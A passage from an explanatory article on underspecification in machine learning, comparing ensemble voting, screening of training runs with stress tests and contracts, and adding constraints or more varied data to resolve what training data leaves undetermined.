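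Voting works only if the members fail independently. It doesn't help with the skin cancer classifiers that all relied on surgical ink, because they share the same fault. Five fine-tuned copies of one base model may also share a fault from pretraining. In the refusal experiments by Chang and colleagues, models from the same pretraining run had almost the same pattern of failures.

On hard inputs, voting can make failure more likely. If 60% of possible models fail on an input, a majority vote of five fails with probability 68%. A five-model ensemble also takes about five times as much compute to train and run, and there is no simple way to take a vote among five long answers from a chatbot.

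### Screening runs

Another option is to train several models, give them all the same stress tests and discard those that fail. If 5% of runs are bad and the tests catch 80% of those without rejecting any good ones, a model that passes has a 1.0% chance of being bad. This takes more training but no extra computation once the model is in use.

The 80% is hard to establish because the developer would need a collection of models with known faults of the right kind. The stress tests also have to measure more than ordinary accuracy. Teney and colleagues argue that a developer needs further information to choose between models that fit equally well, such as validation data from a different source or an expert's judgement about which features should matter.

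D'Amour and colleagues treat each stress test as a check on a *contract*, an explicit statement of how the model should behave. One contract might be that changing "he" to "she" in a medical record never changes a diagnosis of pneumonia. We can check this without knowing the right diagnosis, because any change in the answer is a failure. Comparing answers for individual patients also reveals errors that an average would hide, for example if the edit causes the model to add the diagnosis for ten patients and remove it for ten others.

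If every run fails the stress tests, the failure is probably structural, and screening leaves the developer with no model to release.

### Adding constraints or data

Voting and screening do not make the training data any less ambiguous. Teney and colleagues use the term *underspecification gap* for the difference between the information in a data set and the information a model needs to perform as desired. A developer can close this gap with more informative data or constraints based on knowledge of the task.

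The developer of the model that can recognise birds by either their shape or the natural background could add photographs of birds in cities to the training data. A model that relies on the background will get these wrong, so training will favour recognising birds by shape. However, if only one photograph in 1,000 shows a bird in a city, relying on the background lowers overall accuracy by just 0.1 percentage points. The developer should therefore measure accuracy on those photographs separately. Data from several hospitals or cameras can help in the same way if the misleading clue differs between them.

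The developer could instead build in the knowledge that labels refer to shapes. The right constraint depends on the task. Teney and colleagues note that colour or texture may be more useful than shape for recognising traffic signs. Their method trains several models to rely on different features. Someone then selects the useful features, and further training combines them in a single model. An ordinary ensemble mainly reduces errors that vary from run to run, but this method can also correct an error that ordinary training makes every time.

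D'Amour and colleagues found that such constraints needn't reduce accuracy on familiar data, as when they removed the time of day from their kidney model. Constraints are therefore the most attractive remedy when the developer knows what the data left undetermined. They don't address an ambiguity that nobody has noticed, but in an ensemble, the other models may still outvote those that resolved it badly.

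A new constraint or data source also creates a new procedure. Any earlier estimate of how many runs are bad no longer applies, and the resulting model needs its own test.
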